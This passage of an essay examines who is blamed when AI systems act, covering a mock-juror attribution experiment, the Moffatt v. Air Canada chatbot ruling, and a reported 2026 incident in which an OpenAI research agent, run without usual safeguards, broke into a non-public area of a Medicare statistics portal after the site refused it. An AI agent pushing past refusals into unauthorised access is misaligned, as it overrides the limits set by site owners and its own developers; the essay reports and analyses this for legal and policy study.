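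Brown also appeared to benefit when the AI was divided into parts. His score for cause was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, and his score for blame was 28, compared with 50. Carro and Lagnado think participants spread responsibility among the parts and assigned less of it to the person. If they are right, a firm could make its staff look less guilty just by describing its software in more detail.

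That conclusion needs a better test, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not assign people at random to one description or the other. The average age was 38 in the earlier group and 45 in the later one. The researchers also report that dividing the AI lowered its rating for cause, but this compares the whole AI with the language model alone. The tool was rated 78, almost the same as the undivided AI's 80.

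The stories vary only the AI's autonomy, so the experiments can't show separate effects of agency and autonomy. An experiment could separate them by comparing an AI that can only read accounts with one that can also move money, each with and without a person approving its steps. The paper also has some slips, such as group sizes in the second experiment that add up to 162 when it recruited 159 people. More importantly, giving a fictional character 50 points has no consequences for the participant, whereas a tribunal has to decide who must pay.

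### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

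Moffatt bought tickets there and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument, though people sometimes credit it to Air Canada. He called the argument remarkable and answered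 that a chatbot is still just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. It gave untrue or misleading information.
3. It was careless in doing so.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information.
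5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found all five. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. The airline also relied on its contract terms without giving Rivers a copy. He calculated that the bereavement fares would have been $979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded the $650.88 difference. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

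None of the five points depends on whether the chatbot is an agent. Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was an agent, because companies ordinarily answer for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. If the chatbot had only surrogate agency, the airline would still be responsible. To avoid liability, Air Canada would have needed a chatbot that acted on its own account, with its own duty to customers and, presumably, its own money to pay them.

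Treating a chatbot like a fixed page, though, leaves out how it produced its answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not need any to order a refund. But somebody trying to prevent another wrong answer would need to know whether an employee had written the reply in advance or a model had composed it. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with people's liability for tools they had programmed in advance. The decision also has limited weight as precedent, because other courts need not follow a small-claims decision and neither side argued the point at length.

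### An agent on a Medicare portal

The second case involved a more capable system and no customer. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the website and opened non-public files. Australian officials first gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

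Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without its public models' usual safeguards. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. Staff there found the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

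Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. He described the agent as the one that acted, saying that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government later referred to "a rogue AI agent" in a release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Headlines such as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) also described the agent as acting.

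OpenAI similarly told reporters that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It also said it had found no evidence that the models had accessed patient records. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

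The government and the company therefore agreed that the machine had acted. But Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long to notify the government. Altman acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's.

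In that sentence, OpenAI attributes the action to the models and the lack of intention to itself. Johnson and Verdicchio would surely object that this leaves out the people. Someone at OpenAI decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards and with access to the internet, and the company says it learned of the breach only in August. By Davidson's test, those people might be the agents of the break-in. They started the research on purpose, and "breaking in" could be another description of what they did, as "spilling the coffee" was for the man who thought his cup held tea. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the AI agent made several choices between the start of the research and the break-in.

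But "OpenAI hacked Medicare" would also mislead. It suggests that OpenAI planned it, which neither Albanese nor Marles alleged. It also omits that the agent kept going after the site had refused it, which is the most useful fact for anyone who runs a similar website.

### What followed the breach

The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has not released the review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government plans to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to introduce legislation in 2027. The review also recommended that agencies consider making AI companies report safety incidents by a deadline.

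OpenAI had no clear obligation to report the breach when it happened. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify the government, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

OpenAI does not seem to have faced any legal penalty. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report copied by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The article also says the agent broke no current law. That may be too strong, since no court has considered the matter and several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. When a reporter asked Albanese whether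 OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

One option now before the government is a "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model that "engages in harmful conduct" would commit the offence if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This wording attributes the conduct to the model but holds the company responsible. Prosecutors presumably would not have to decide whether the model was autonomous or prove that anybody at the company meant to break in, which would be difficult when the staff had only wanted figures on medical spending.

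Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison of the AI to a gun fits poorly with the government's description of a rogue agent, but the proposed offence would apply under either description.

### Where the wording could still matter

In both cases somebody described the machine as the actor, but people turned to the company for an answer. The companies faced very different consequences, and the descriptions don't explain the difference. Air Canada had to pay because negligence law already covered careless statements to customers and Moffatt had lost a sum that Rivers could calculate. OpenAI had to explain itself to a prime minister but, as far as anyone has reported, not to a court. No reporting law applied, and the harm was small and hard to value in money.

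These cases were also easy in one respect, because only one company could plausibly be held responsible in each. Air Canada ran its own website, and OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent. The invoice assistant involves a model company, a software company and the firm, and each could blame the other two. They have less room to do so under rules that assign duties to each role in advance, as the EU's AI Act does. They have much more when a jury has to divide the blame by percentage, as the Florida jury did when it found Tesla 33% responsible.

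The results on divided machines could matter here. Jurors might assign less of the loss to the firm if a lawyer says that "the language model planned the payment and the banking tool sent it" than if she says that "the firm's software sent it". Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same facts, randomly assigning each juror one of the two wordings, and asking them to divide the loss in percentages that add up to 100.
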